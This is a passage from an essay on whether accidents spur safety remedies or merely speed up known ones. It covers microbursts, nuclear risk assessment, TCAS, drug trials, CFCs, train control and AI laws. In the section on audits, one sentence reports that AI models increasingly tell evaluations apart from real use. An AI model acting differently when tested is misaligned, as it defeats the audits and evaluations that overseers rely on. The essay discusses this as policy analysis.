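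Her parallel holds best for the use of technology that people don't yet understand, since river crews ran thousands of boilers while believing false theories about why boilers burst. It is weaker for testing. A boiler that holds 150 pounds will also hold 120, because the stress on the iron rises steadily with the pressure, but a program that gives the right answer for an input of 150 can still fail at 120. Steam engines also changed much more slowly than software does. The western river engine had reached its final form in most respects by the end of the 1830s, so an improvement to one boat usually worked on the next.

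### Wind shear

Wind shear is a change in wind speed or direction over a short distance. On 24 June 1975, Eastern Airlines flight 66 crashed in a storm while approaching Kennedy airport in New York, killing 113 people. Ted Fujita, a meteorologist at the University of Chicago, studied eyewitness reports and the flight recorder and concluded that a column of falling air had probably brought the aircraft down. He called this a "downburst", and later used "microburst" for one no more than 2.5 miles wide at the ground.

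Fujita's work began before the crash. University of Chicago Magazine's *Ted Fujita* traces it to 1947, when he climbed a mountain in Japan during a thunderstorm and found signs of a downdraft in his pressure readings. In April 1974, after more than 140 tornadoes had hit the South and Midwest in a day, he surveyed the damage from the air. Henson (2014), in *Tornadoes, microbursts, and silver linings*, recounts that he saw hundreds of trees lying outwards from a centre like the rays of a star, instead of in the swirl a tornado leaves. Fujita compared the pattern to a garden hose pointed at the ground, and he attributed about 15 per cent of the 2,598 miles of damage to such downdrafts.

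In a microburst, air cooled by a storm's rain sinks, hits the ground and spreads out in all directions. This spreading air endangers aircraft close to landing. Suppose an airliner flies at an airspeed of 140 knots into a 30-knot headwind on the near side of a microburst, so its ground speed is 110 knots. If it crosses the centre and meets a 30-knot tailwind before its ground speed can change, its airspeed drops to 80 knots. Lift varies with the square of airspeed, so at the same angle of attack the wings now produce (80/140)², or about a third, of their earlier lift. The headwind also comes first and pushes the aircraft above its intended path, which tempts pilots to reduce power just before the tailwind reduces their lift.

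Most researchers thought even a strong downdraft would weaken before it reached the ground. Fujita's methods made his claim harder to accept. He published most of this work outside peer-reviewed journals. Two colleagues who later reviewed it, Jim Wilson and Roger Wakimoto, thought journal reviewers would have objected to his unusual analysis and many unstated assumptions. The critics were wrong about microbursts, but they were reasonable to ask for measurements, because he had inferred the wind from fallen trees and a wrecked aircraft.

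Measuring microbursts required Doppler radar. Ordinary weather radar detects rain, but Doppler radar also measures how fast the rain is moving towards or away from it, so a microburst shows up as air approaching on the near side and receding on the far side. The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) owned two portable Doppler radars, among only a handful in the world available for research. These and a third radar formed the core of NIMROD, a 1978 field campaign in Illinois. On 29 May, NIMROD recorded the first microburst seen on radar, and according to the US National Science Foundation it detected about 50 in total. A 1982 campaign near Denver found more than 180. One strong microburst there came from a cloud so faint on radar that it barely counted as a shower, so pilots could not rely on staying out of heavy rain to avoid microbursts.

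Accounts differ on how soon the evidence persuaded people. Henson writes that the campaigns quickly convinced the sceptics, but Smith (2024), in *Why Fujita's Downburst Discovery Was Important Beyond Aviation*, recalls that wide acceptance took another seven years. He estimates that nearly 300 airline passengers died in that time. Smith, a meteorologist, admired Fujita and took photographs that helped confirm the hypothesis, so he may remember the opposition as stronger than it was.

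In August 1985 Delta flight 191 flew into a rain shower on its approach to Dallas–Fort Worth. Other aircraft had just passed through the shower and landed normally. The captain called to abandon the landing, but the aircraft touched down about a mile short of the runway and hit a water tank. The crash killed 137 people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, instruments by the eastern runways measured gusts of 100 miles an hour, while the western runways were dry and partly sunny.

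AVweb's *Wind Shear* credits the Delta crash with major advances in pilot training, the use of simulators and the installation of special Doppler radars at airports. NCAR and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory wrote software that turned readings from those radars and from wind sensors on the ground into warnings. Microbursts caused a major American accident every year or two in the 1970s and early 1980s, but almost none after the mid-1990s.

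Eastern 66 led to a research programme on aviation that built on Fujita's observation about trees. This supports the development claim, although his idea and the radars both predated the crash. By the time of the Delta crash, much of the remedy already existed. John McCarthy of NCAR had worked in the control tower of Denver's Stapleton airport since the summer of 1984, on a project to locate wind shear and help aircraft avoid it. If one summer at one airport is enough to show that a method works, the Delta crash sped up the spread of a known remedy.

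### Three Mile Island and probabilistic risk assessment

Designers of the first nuclear reactors had to guard against accidents that had never happened. They drew up a list of accidents that seemed credible, such as a burst pipe, and built defences against each of them. For everything else they relied partly on distance. In the late 1940s an advisory committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed that nobody should live within a certain number of miles of a reactor:

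distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

One reactor at Hanford, the government's plutonium works in Washington state, produced 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of 250,000 is 500, and the rule divided that by 100 to keep people five miles away. For a reactor of 3 million kilowatts, the distance would be about 17 miles. The committee openly justified the rule by how little the committee knew. The rule used restriction in place of a safety method, and it soon became unworkable even at remote Hanford.

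Analysts who use probabilistic risk assessment ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. One of their main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate in the tree means that several failures must all happen, and if they are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate means that any one of them is enough, and the analyst adds their probabilities and subtracts the overlap.

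In an invented reactor, a pressure relief valve opens once a year. The fuel overheats if the valve then sticks open AND the core loses its replacement water. The valve sticks 2 per cent of the time. The replacement water stops if both emergency pumps fail OR an operator switches them off by mistake. Each pump fails 1 per cent of the time, so both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The operator makes the mistake 1 per cent of the time. The OR gate gives 0.0001 + 0.01 − (0.0001 × 0.01), or about 0.0101, and the AND gate gives 0.02 × 0.0101 ≈ 0.0002. The fuel can be expected to overheat about once in 5,000 years of operation, or once every 50 years in a country with 100 such reactors.

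If the analyst leaves out the operator's branch, the answer becomes 0.02 × 0.0001, or once in 500,000 years, which makes the reactor look 100 times safer than it is. Another common mistake is to assume that failures are independent. If a bad repair disables both pumps at once one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding a third pump does not help if the same mechanic repairs it in the same way.

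Engineers spent more than 20 years trying to make such calculations work for reactors. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts with a 1953 memorandum by a General Electric statistician at Hanford. The Hanford project failed within months because the engineers could not think of every path to an accident, and they and the statisticians did not understand each other's subjects. In the 1960s, a contractor estimated a rate as low as one catastrophe per reactor in 10^16 years, about 700,000 times the age of the universe. The government did not use the estimate. The nuclear industry took fault trees from engineers who had developed them for the Minuteman missile.

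Political pressure finally led to a full study. In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel, a critic of nuclear testing, asked to see an unpublished 1965 report on the damage a reactor accident could do. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, refused but promised a new study. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team of more than 50 people, who studied two reactors over three years and completed the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in October 1975. Designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the team found that small leaks and human errors mattered more than people had thought.

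Critics attacked the way the study presented its results. The head of the commission had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice, although the odds for reactors, unlike those at poker, were not exact. In September 1978 an outside committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had understated the uncertainty and that the summary claimed far more than the analysis supported. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) describes a "chilling effect" on staff who worked with the method. The industry's research institute disagreed about the study's numbers, arguing that they were more likely too pessimistic than too optimistic.

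On 28 March 1979, two months after the NRC's retreat, pumps in the cooling system failed at a Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened as intended and then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it had closed. The operators turned off pumps that the reactor needed, and part of the fuel melted. Rasmussen's team had drawn attention to this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error.

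The accident differed in some ways from those the team had analyzed. The reactor came from a different manufacturer, and none of the team's sequences had operators switching off the pumps because they misread an instrument. But the team had expected the containment building to hold in such an accident, and it largely did. The accident showed that the team had been studying the right kinds of failure, though it could not show that their probabilities were right, since an event that happens on average once in 5,000 years may still happen in the first ten.

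The NRC then began research on earthquakes, fires and human error. Its research director, Saul Levine, had wanted most of this work since the study came out. The NRC was slower to use risk assessment in regulation. The study had also identified the danger of a plant losing all its electrical power, and the NRC issued a rule on that in 1988. In 1995, 16 years after the accident and 20 after the study, it adopted a general policy of using risk assessment.

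This case fits the selection claim well, since the accident led people back to an existing method that had just lost its official support. An earlier incident had helped to develop that method by prompting new research. In March 1975, four years before the accident, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables. The team added an estimate of the risk from such a fire to the study, and others later built methods and computer models for fire risk.

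### Airborne collision avoidance

On 30 June 1956 two airliners, a TWA Super Constellation and a United DC-7, collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says in its guide to the current collision warning system that the accident started the effort to develop one. But people were already worried about collisions, and NASA's *Collision Avoidance System* dates the search for a warning system to the mid-1950s and attributes it to growing traffic. DHMI, Turkey's airports authority, dates the system's central idea to 1955, the year before the accident.

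The idea came from John Morrell, who worked for the electronics company Bendix. He proposed to warn pilots according to the time left before two aircraft come closest, and not the distance between them. The time, called tau, is

tau = distance between the aircraft ÷ speed at which the distance is shrinking

Suppose two jets fly straight at each other, each at 480 knots. They close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute, so when they are 8 miles apart, tau (distance divided by closing speed) is half a minute. If one jet instead follows another and is 60 knots faster, they close at one mile a minute, and tau at 8 miles is eight minutes. An alarm set to go off at 8 miles would come barely in time in the head-on case and far too early in the other. An alarm set to a tau of 35 seconds gives the pilots the same time to act in both cases, going off at about 9.3 miles in the head-on case and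 0.6 miles in the other. Tau can mislead when two aircraft are near each other but closing slowly, so modern systems also check the distance.

Besides knowing when to warn pilots, designers had to keep the two crews from turning the same way or both climbing. That required a reliable link between the aircraft, which early designs lacked because they were meant to work without the other aircraft's cooperation. By the early 1970s manufacturers had systems that worked when test pilots staged near-collisions. The FAA and the airlines rejected them because too many false alarms near busy airports would have made pilots stop trusting them. The systems also protected an aircraft only from others with the same equipment, so the first airline to buy one would have gained very little.

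The solution was to use the transponders that most aircraft already carried. A transponder is a radio that replies automatically to a signal from the ground, which lets air traffic controllers track the aircraft. In the mid-1970s the FAA concentrated on a system that sent its own signals to other aircraft's transponders and used the replies to work out each aircraft's distance and height. The FAA expanded the programme after a light aircraft hit an airliner over San Diego in 1978. In 1981 it settled on a version called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS.

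*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how TCAS works. TCAS contacts nearby aircraft once a second. When a collision looks possible within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and start to look for the other aircraft. At 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS tells them to climb or descend, whichever leaves more room. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate to choose opposite directions. TCAS never advises a turn, because it cannot measure the direction to the other aircraft accurately enough.

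Piedmont Airlines carried a prototype of the collision-avoidance system TCAS for about 900 hours in 1982, but the pilots could not see its display. On 31 August 1986 an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles. In 1987 Piedmont flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours, and the pilots could follow its advice. Congress made the system compulsory the same year. TCAS entered regular service in June 1990, and all airliners with more than 30 seats in American airspace had to carry it by the end of 1993, after Congress extended the original deadline.

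The Cerritos collision therefore happened when the remedy was nearly ready but not fully proven. Engineers had shown by 1982 that the equipment could detect other aircraft in normal traffic, but they had not shown that airline pilots would follow its advisories safely, which was at least half of its purpose. Whether the remedy was known at the time of the collision depends on which of the two Piedmont trials is taken as sufficient evidence.

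The FAA's simulations suggest that critical near-collisions are less than a tenth as frequent with TCAS as without it, even though it occasionally causes one. The record of real collisions is harder to interpret. Kuchar and Drumm report that the collision rate per flight hour had fallen tenfold since 1970, but some of the fall came before TCAS, and they also credit better surveillance and procedures. Further accidents led to software changes. In 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, after one crew flew the opposite way to TCAS's advice, and designers later made TCAS quicker to reverse its instructions in such cases.

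### What the four histories have in common

The dates depend on several judgments already described, especially about when a remedy was good enough to count.

| Hazard | First described | Remedy first shown | Main incidents | General use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosions | By 1824 | 1830s to about 1850, depending on the device | 1830, 1838 | 1850s |
| Microbursts | 1975 | 1984 | 1975, 1985 | Mid-1990s |
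| Small reactor leaks | 1975 | 1975 (a method of measuring the risk) | 1979 | From 1995 |
| Mid-air collisions | By 1955 | 1982 to 1987 | 1956, 1986 | 1993 |

Three accidents started or greatly enlarged a programme of research. The Helen McGregor explosion led to the Franklin Institute's experiments, Eastern 66 to the microburst campaigns, and the Grand Canyon collision to decades of work on warning systems. None of these programmes quickly produced a working remedy. Bache's team took about six years to explain boiler explosions. Researchers took three years to see a microburst on radar and nine to try out warnings at an airport, while collision avoidance took 26 years to reach its first airline trial. The length of the delay depended a good deal on what technology already existed. Fujita's colleagues could borrow Doppler radars, but the designers of collision-avoidance systems in the 1950s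 had to wait for transponders and better electronics.

Later accidents mostly led people to spread or revive earlier research. This is true of Three Mile Island and the Delta crash, and largely of Cerritos. The Moselle disaster is a partial exception, because Congress had the Franklin Institute's findings in 1838 and still passed a law without proper tests. The remedies took 7 to 16 years after these accidents to come into general use, counting the 14 years from the Moselle to the act of 1852. Even when research had supplied most of a remedy, people needed years to write rules, build equipment and train its users.

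The histories therefore give some support to both claims, at different stages. An early accident can direct research towards a hazard, and partly because of that research, a remedy already exists when a later accident happens. But in every case the research that followed the first accident also built on older work, such as Morrell's proposal of 1955 or Fujita's tornado survey. None of the cases supports a strong version of the development claim, in which the accident starts the work from nothing.

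Four chosen cases cannot show how often any of this happens. Like Chatsworth, they are famous because something came of them, and the list leaves out ideas that were like Fujita's but turned out to be wrong. Even within these cases, many accidents changed very little. The Aetna explosion of 1824 led to neither research nor a law. *Air Safety FAA's Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, a report by GAO, the congressional auditor, lists 329 mid-air collisions in American airspace between 1975 and 1986, only 29 of which involved commercial airlines. Cerritos was one of those 29, and it was the one that led to the law.

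The cases also give little evidence of how much sooner remedies spread because of an accident. Steamboat explosions were becoming rarer per mile travelled long before the act of 1852, and mid-air collisions were becoming rarer per flight hour before TCAS. A history of only the disasters and the laws would miss both improvements, but the falling rates do not show when the remedies would have spread without the accidents. The FAA had been committed to TCAS for five years before Cerritos and might have required it by the mid-1990s anyway. It might also have gone on testing for years, as it had after San Diego.

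## Laws passed after disasters and the methods they relied on

After the Cerritos collision, Congress required a warning system that engineers had almost finished. Other disasters have led to laws that relied on methods few people could use, and many have led to no law. Political scientists have tried to explain these differences, and their best-known theory resembles the selection claim.

### Policy windows

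In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon published a theory that describes policymaking as three "streams" that run largely independently. According to *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, the problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains ideas and solutions that people inside and outside government have developed, and the political stream contains conditions such as the national mood. Change becomes likely when the three meet in a "policy window". People Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs" help join the streams, usually by presenting a solution they already favour as the answer to the new problem.

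In Kingdon's account, according to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), attention can shift quickly, but solutions take a long time because specialists have to revise them until a large and scattered community finds them technically and politically acceptable. A disaster can put a problem at the top of the agenda immediately without speeding up this revision.

Kingdon counts a proposal as a "solution" if enough people will accept it, even if nobody has shown that it works. A bill can therefore be ready before the method it depends on. For each law below, it helps to ask separately whether a bill existed before the disaster and whether anyone had shown that its method worked.

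Researchers have often applied Kingdon's theory loosely. DeLeo and his co-authors found 3,459 English-language articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon or later accounts of his theory, but only 334 whose abstracts presented them as applying it. An earlier review found that analysts defined the same terms differently. If a researcher treats the passage of a law as proof that a policy window was open, no case can contradict the theory.

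### Which disasters change policy

Thomas Birkland has done much of the systematic work on how disasters affect policymaking. He defines a "focusing event" as a sudden and fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals a risk of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. His book *After Disaster* compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that most focusing events changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to widen the discussion and others to contain it.

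Greater attention doesn't always lead to better policy. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* tracks legislation on earthquakes and hurricanes, and examines whether New York Times stories about them from 1990 to 2002 discussed policy and science or only obvious facts such as wind speed. Engineers have long known how to reduce damage through better building codes and limits on where people build, and a 2005 study estimated that each dollar spent on such prevention saved four dollars. But Congress mostly paid for relief. From 1988 to mid-1996, spending under the main federal prevention programme was less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief, and communities usually had to suffer a disaster before they could get prevention money.

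Birkland examines conditions for change that include media attention, advocacy groups and existing policy ideas. There were plenty of ideas for dealing with natural hazards, but no popular movement behind them. Politicians were also rewarded quickly for relief, whereas the benefits of prevention might never be visible. A known remedy is therefore not enough to produce a good law.

A disaster can also lead Congress to fund research. The National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act of 1977, which followed large earthquakes in Alaska and California, supported work on prevention and prediction. Despite this funding, scientists still cannot reliably predict the time and place of an earthquake.

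Other evidence suggests that disasters change fewer politicians' minds than histories of famous laws imply. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) studied 15 House of Representatives votes linked to five disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On average, members were less likely to take the environmental side in these votes than in other environmental votes. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to move towards the environmental side.

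As Kahn recognises, the result may partly reflect what members were voting on, since campaigners may propose stricter measures after a disaster than at other times. After Three Mile Island, the House voted 254 to 135 against a six-month halt to permits for new reactors, but in a vote outside Kahn's sample it agreed, by 350 to 10, to spend more on training inspectors.

Matejova (2023) argues in *Silver Linings* that some disasters are "critical junctures", which put institutions on a path they would not otherwise have taken. In the 1970s Congress repeatedly failed to agree on a federal oil spill policy despite several large spills. In 1989 the Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and the next year Congress required double hulls, emergency plans and spill drills. Matejova attributes the different response partly to the location, which many Americans regarded as unspoiled wilderness.

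Matejova's argument is convincing for the law but weaker for the technology, since American officials had proposed double bottoms for tankers at an international conference in 1973. Her account of the Torrey Canyon, which spilled its oil off Cornwall in 1967, also fits the selection claim. Britain had no plan for a spill of that size, and scientists knew little about how oil affects the sea. Under pressure to save the beaches, the government used caustic detergents that did further harm. Matejova chose three of the most influential spills, so her cases cannot show how often spills have such effects.

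### Thalidomide and the drug trial

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for morning sickness in the late 1950s and early 1960s, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence of its safety. Even so, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company seeking to sell it in the US had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors for trials. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women, 17 of whom later reported having infants with deformities.

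Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, which he had introduced to lower prices and increase government control of the industry. In June 1962 government and industry officials put forward a version without his patent provisions, Kefauver objected, and the bill seemed dead. In July he told the press about thalidomide, partly to revive the bill. Both houses passed the revised bill unanimously on 2 October. Kefauver acted as one of Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, although the final law left out most of his original measures on prices.

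The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers use chance to decide which patients receive the new drug and which receive a placebo or the usual treatment. The groups should then be alike on average, so if one does much better, the drug is probably the reason. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes how the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random assignment to test streptomycin against tuberculosis soon after the Second World War. Britain could not afford enough of the drug to treat everyone, which made it easier to justify giving it to only some patients.

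The method was therefore more than a decade old, but according to Quality Digest, Robert Temple, a senior FDA official, said that most people did not know how to run controlled trials when the law first required them. FDA staff spent years building this expertise by finding faults in the trials that companies submitted and writing guidance to correct them.

An earlier law relied even less on an established method. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine without testing it on animals or people. It contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to use "all methods reasonably applicable" to show that new drugs were safe, but it did not specify the methods. Junod concludes that disasters increased the FDA's legal powers without a matching improvement in the science of testing. The FDA did not use its powers to regulate clinical trials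 until 1961.

The thalidomide disaster helped pass the 1962 law, which is best known for requiring companies to prove in controlled trials, already a known method, that their drugs worked. That requirement mainly addressed a different problem and would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The pharmacologist Louis Lasagna had even run a placebo-controlled trial of it, but a trial of a sleeping pill does not show what the drug does to a fetus. Other parts of the law fitted the disaster better, because they required companies to report serious side effects and limited how freely they could hand out experimental drugs.

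### The ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that these gases could destroy ozone, which shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then reacts in two steps:

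Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and then passes it to another oxygen atom. The chlorine ends the cycle unchanged, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Governments began to act on CFCs before scientists reported the ozone hole. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century.

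The Montreal Protocol is a less clear case for the selection claim than it looks, because neither the science nor the remedy was complete. Molina and Rowland's theory implied gradual thinning of the ozone layer and had not predicted a hole over Antarctica. Researchers later traced the hole to reactions on the surface of icy polar clouds, but the decisive aircraft measurements were still under way when governments signed the treaty. The negotiators relied mainly on the general theory from the previous decade. The work on the hole helped to justify the later decision to phase out CFCs completely.

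The chemical company DuPont had studied several replacements for ozone-depleting substances, but in 1986 it said that it would need about five years to bring them to market, and only if regulation created demand. The Montreal Protocol could work without a finished replacement for every use because it started with a partial cut and allowed governments to tighten the limits as knowledge improved. By recent estimates, countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

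### Train control and its deadline

Both chambers of Congress had already passed versions of a rail safety bill when trains collided at Chatsworth in 2008. President George W. Bush signed the final act 34 days after the crash. It required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain dangerous chemicals.

A positive train control computer tracks the train's position and speed, receives signal and speed limit data, and calculates when the train must start to brake. If the engineer does not act in time, the computer applies the brakes. Stopping distance is about v² ÷ 2a, where v is the train's speed and a is its deceleration. A freight train travelling at 50 miles an hour, or 22.4 metres per second, and slowing by 0.15 metres per second every second needs 22.4² ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1,670 metres to stop, just over a mile. The true distance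 depends on the train's weight and length, the slope and the condition of the brakes. If the calculation underestimates the brakes, the computer will stop trains too early and delay others, but if it overestimates them, trains may stop too late.

Amtrak had used a form of train control on part of its line between Washington and Boston since 2000, so the remedy had already been used on a small scale. The new law demanded much more, because American railways run on one another's tracks and locomotives from many companies had to work with equipment installed by others. The companies also needed radio frequencies, thousands of antennas and detailed maps of their lines. In 2015 Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress.

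Companies missed the deadline, but the law still made them finish engineering work that they had put off for decades and might have put off again without a date. Before they finished, people continued to die in the kind of accident that train control was meant to prevent. In May 2015, an Amtrak train in Philadelphia derailed on a curve where the system was not yet working. It was traveling at more than twice the speed limit, and eight people died.

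### Disasters and international agreements

Treaties are harder to pass than national laws because governments must also agree with one another. A study for people who work on AI governance compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to find out when a "warning shot" leads to an international agreement. It used the term broadly, to include large disasters and scientific discoveries. The study identified five conditions: an established international body with expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, governments with compatible interests, and a ready-to-use solution.

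The Chernobyl reactor in the Soviet Union exploded in April 1986, and fallout reached much of Europe. Within five months, governments agreed on two treaties, one on warning other countries of nuclear accidents and one on providing assistance after them. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the staff and the trust of both sides in the Cold War, and in the two years before the accident it had published guidelines on both subjects that the drafters could work from. The treaties spread procedures for warning and assistance but did not contain a new way to make reactors safer.

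COVID-19 met some of the conditions but not others. It harmed people worldwide, and the World Health Organization already existed, but governments disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without the United States and without strong enforcement.

The study offers a useful checklist but cannot show that all five conditions matter. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the study has only four main cases. It derived the conditions from those same cases, which it chose because they were well documented and often came up in debates about AI. It acknowledges that the conditions overlap. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan, even though the same agency existed and the cause was clear. To test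 the checklist, researchers would need to score a much larger set of disasters without knowing which led to treaties.

### AI laws and the methods they assume

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has a history similar to that of Kefauver's bill. Companion chatbots are programs that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. State senators introduced the bill three months later. In August 2025, while legislators were still considering it, a couple in California sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son. The governor signed the bill that October.

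The law requires operators to have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to crisis services. Referral is familiar and easy to carry out, but recognising who needs it is harder. The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Clinicians have tested questionnaires for this purpose, but these depend on a patient answering set questions. A chatbot operator has to judge from ordinary conversation, which may include jokes, fiction or worry about somebody else.

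Suppose 10,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users are at risk, and a detector identifies 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 users correctly and 99,900 by mistake, so only about 8 per cent of its alerts will be right. That may be acceptable if the chatbot only displays a helpline number, because a mistaken alert does little harm, but it would be a poor basis for calling the police. The law's remedy therefore suits an imprecise method, though the detector would still miss 1,000 at-risk users.

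SB 243 also requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone can check whether a chatbot displays the reminder, but compliance alone does not show whether the reminder protects a distressed teenager.

Audits are harder to define because the word covers two kinds of work. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and controlled access to its models, using methods familiar from other industries. Judging whether the model itself is safe requires an evaluation that predicts how it will behave in use, but Bengio and colleagues reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits of developers of the largest models. SB 53, passed the next year, instead requires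 large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. Neither bill was a response to a particular disaster.

Compulsory audits without a standard could be as ineffective as the steamboat inspections of 1838. The pressure test of 1852 had a clear pass mark. Auditors of AI models can apply a similar pass mark to some security measures, but no equivalent is accepted for a model's general behaviour.

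The European Union has tried to deal with this gap by referring to methods that researchers may still improve. The first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added a chapter on them after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which showed what such models could do but was not itself an incident. The final act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Like the American drug law of 1938, this requirement can become stricter without a new vote as methods improve. Until they do, a developer may be able to comply by using a weak test.

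A law can help create the expertise it needs, as the 1962 amendments did for drug trials. In that case, though, the FDA could reject bad trials, and its staff learned from reviewing them year after year. Audit requirements for AI would be more likely to build expertise if a regulator had the staff to examine the audits and the power to reject them, and less likely if companies could choose their auditors and nobody compared the results.

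### Do such laws fit the last accident?

Critics argue that hurried legislators write rules aimed at the accident they have just seen, or rules that suit existing companies. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1962 amendments an example of "crisis-driven regulatory panic". It objects mainly that they reinforced animal testing, although thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. Scientists showed in 1962 that the drug does cause them in rabbits, which weakens the example because testing in several species could have revealed the danger. The objection is still reasonable against a rule that accepts one convenient test.

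Train control is a better example for the critics. In 2010 the federal railway regulator estimated that, over 20 years, it would cost about 20 times what it would save by preventing accidents. Most people who die on American railways are trespassers or are hit at road crossings, and train control does little for them. A legislator trying to save the most lives with the same money would probably have spent it elsewhere.

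There is also evidence that such laws can benefit established companies. *Orphans in the Market* notes that the 1962 law dropped most of Kefauver's provisions on price competition but kept the requirement for rigorous, costly trials. Large companies can afford these trials more easily than small ones. Drugs for rare diseases became "orphans" because too few patients would buy them to cover the cost of the trials, and in 1983 Congress passed a separate law to encourage their development.

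Defenders can reply that a rule may be good even if it benefits an established company. DuPont stood to profit from selling substitutes for CFCs, and its change of position made the Montreal Protocol easier to agree. They can also point out that if lawmakers wait for a calmer time, often nothing passes, as Birkland's work on prevention suggests. The Montreal Protocol reduced the risk of leaving an early mistake in law by requiring governments to review its limits regularly against new scientific evidence. AI laws could require similar reviews of their tests, though a review would improve the tests only if researchers had developed better ones by then.

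## How long known remedies took to spread

Most safety methods spread without a law, as organisations decide one by one whether they are worth adopting. This can take decades, whereas a law can require a better method as soon as one exists. Computer makers took about 30 years to adopt one defence against a common programming error, and the Royal Navy took nearly 50 to issue lemon juice against scurvy. The selection claim implies that incidents speed up the spread of known remedies, and delays this long leave plenty of time for that to happen.

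### A programming error described in 1972

Programs store data in fixed-size areas of memory called buffers. In the programming language C, which dates from the early 1970s and still underlies most operating systems, nothing automatically stops a program from putting too much into a buffer. If a program sets aside 16 characters for a name and someone sends 40, the extra 24 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. Often this only crashes the program. But the neighbouring memory may hold the "return address", where the processor goes for its next instructions, and an attacker who changes that address may be able to take over the computer.

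*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described an operating system that moved data without properly checking the addresses. A user could overwrite part of the system, insert instructions and take control of the machine. The report also described programs that searched memory for data left behind by other users, such as passwords. Erasing the memory after each use would have prevented this, but it took computer time, and Anderson reported that most users were unwilling to pay for that time.

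At least one operating system, Multics, already had good protection against buffer overflows. Its designers began work in 1965 on a system for many users who might not trust one another. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) found essentially no buffer overflows in its published history of security problems. They credit the language PL/I, in which programmers had to set a maximum length for every piece of text, so the computer cut off anything longer. The hardware also blocked data from running as code, which defeated most attacks that relied on inserting instructions. Karger and Schell both worked on Multics and may favor it, but they claim only that these features made overflows much less likely.

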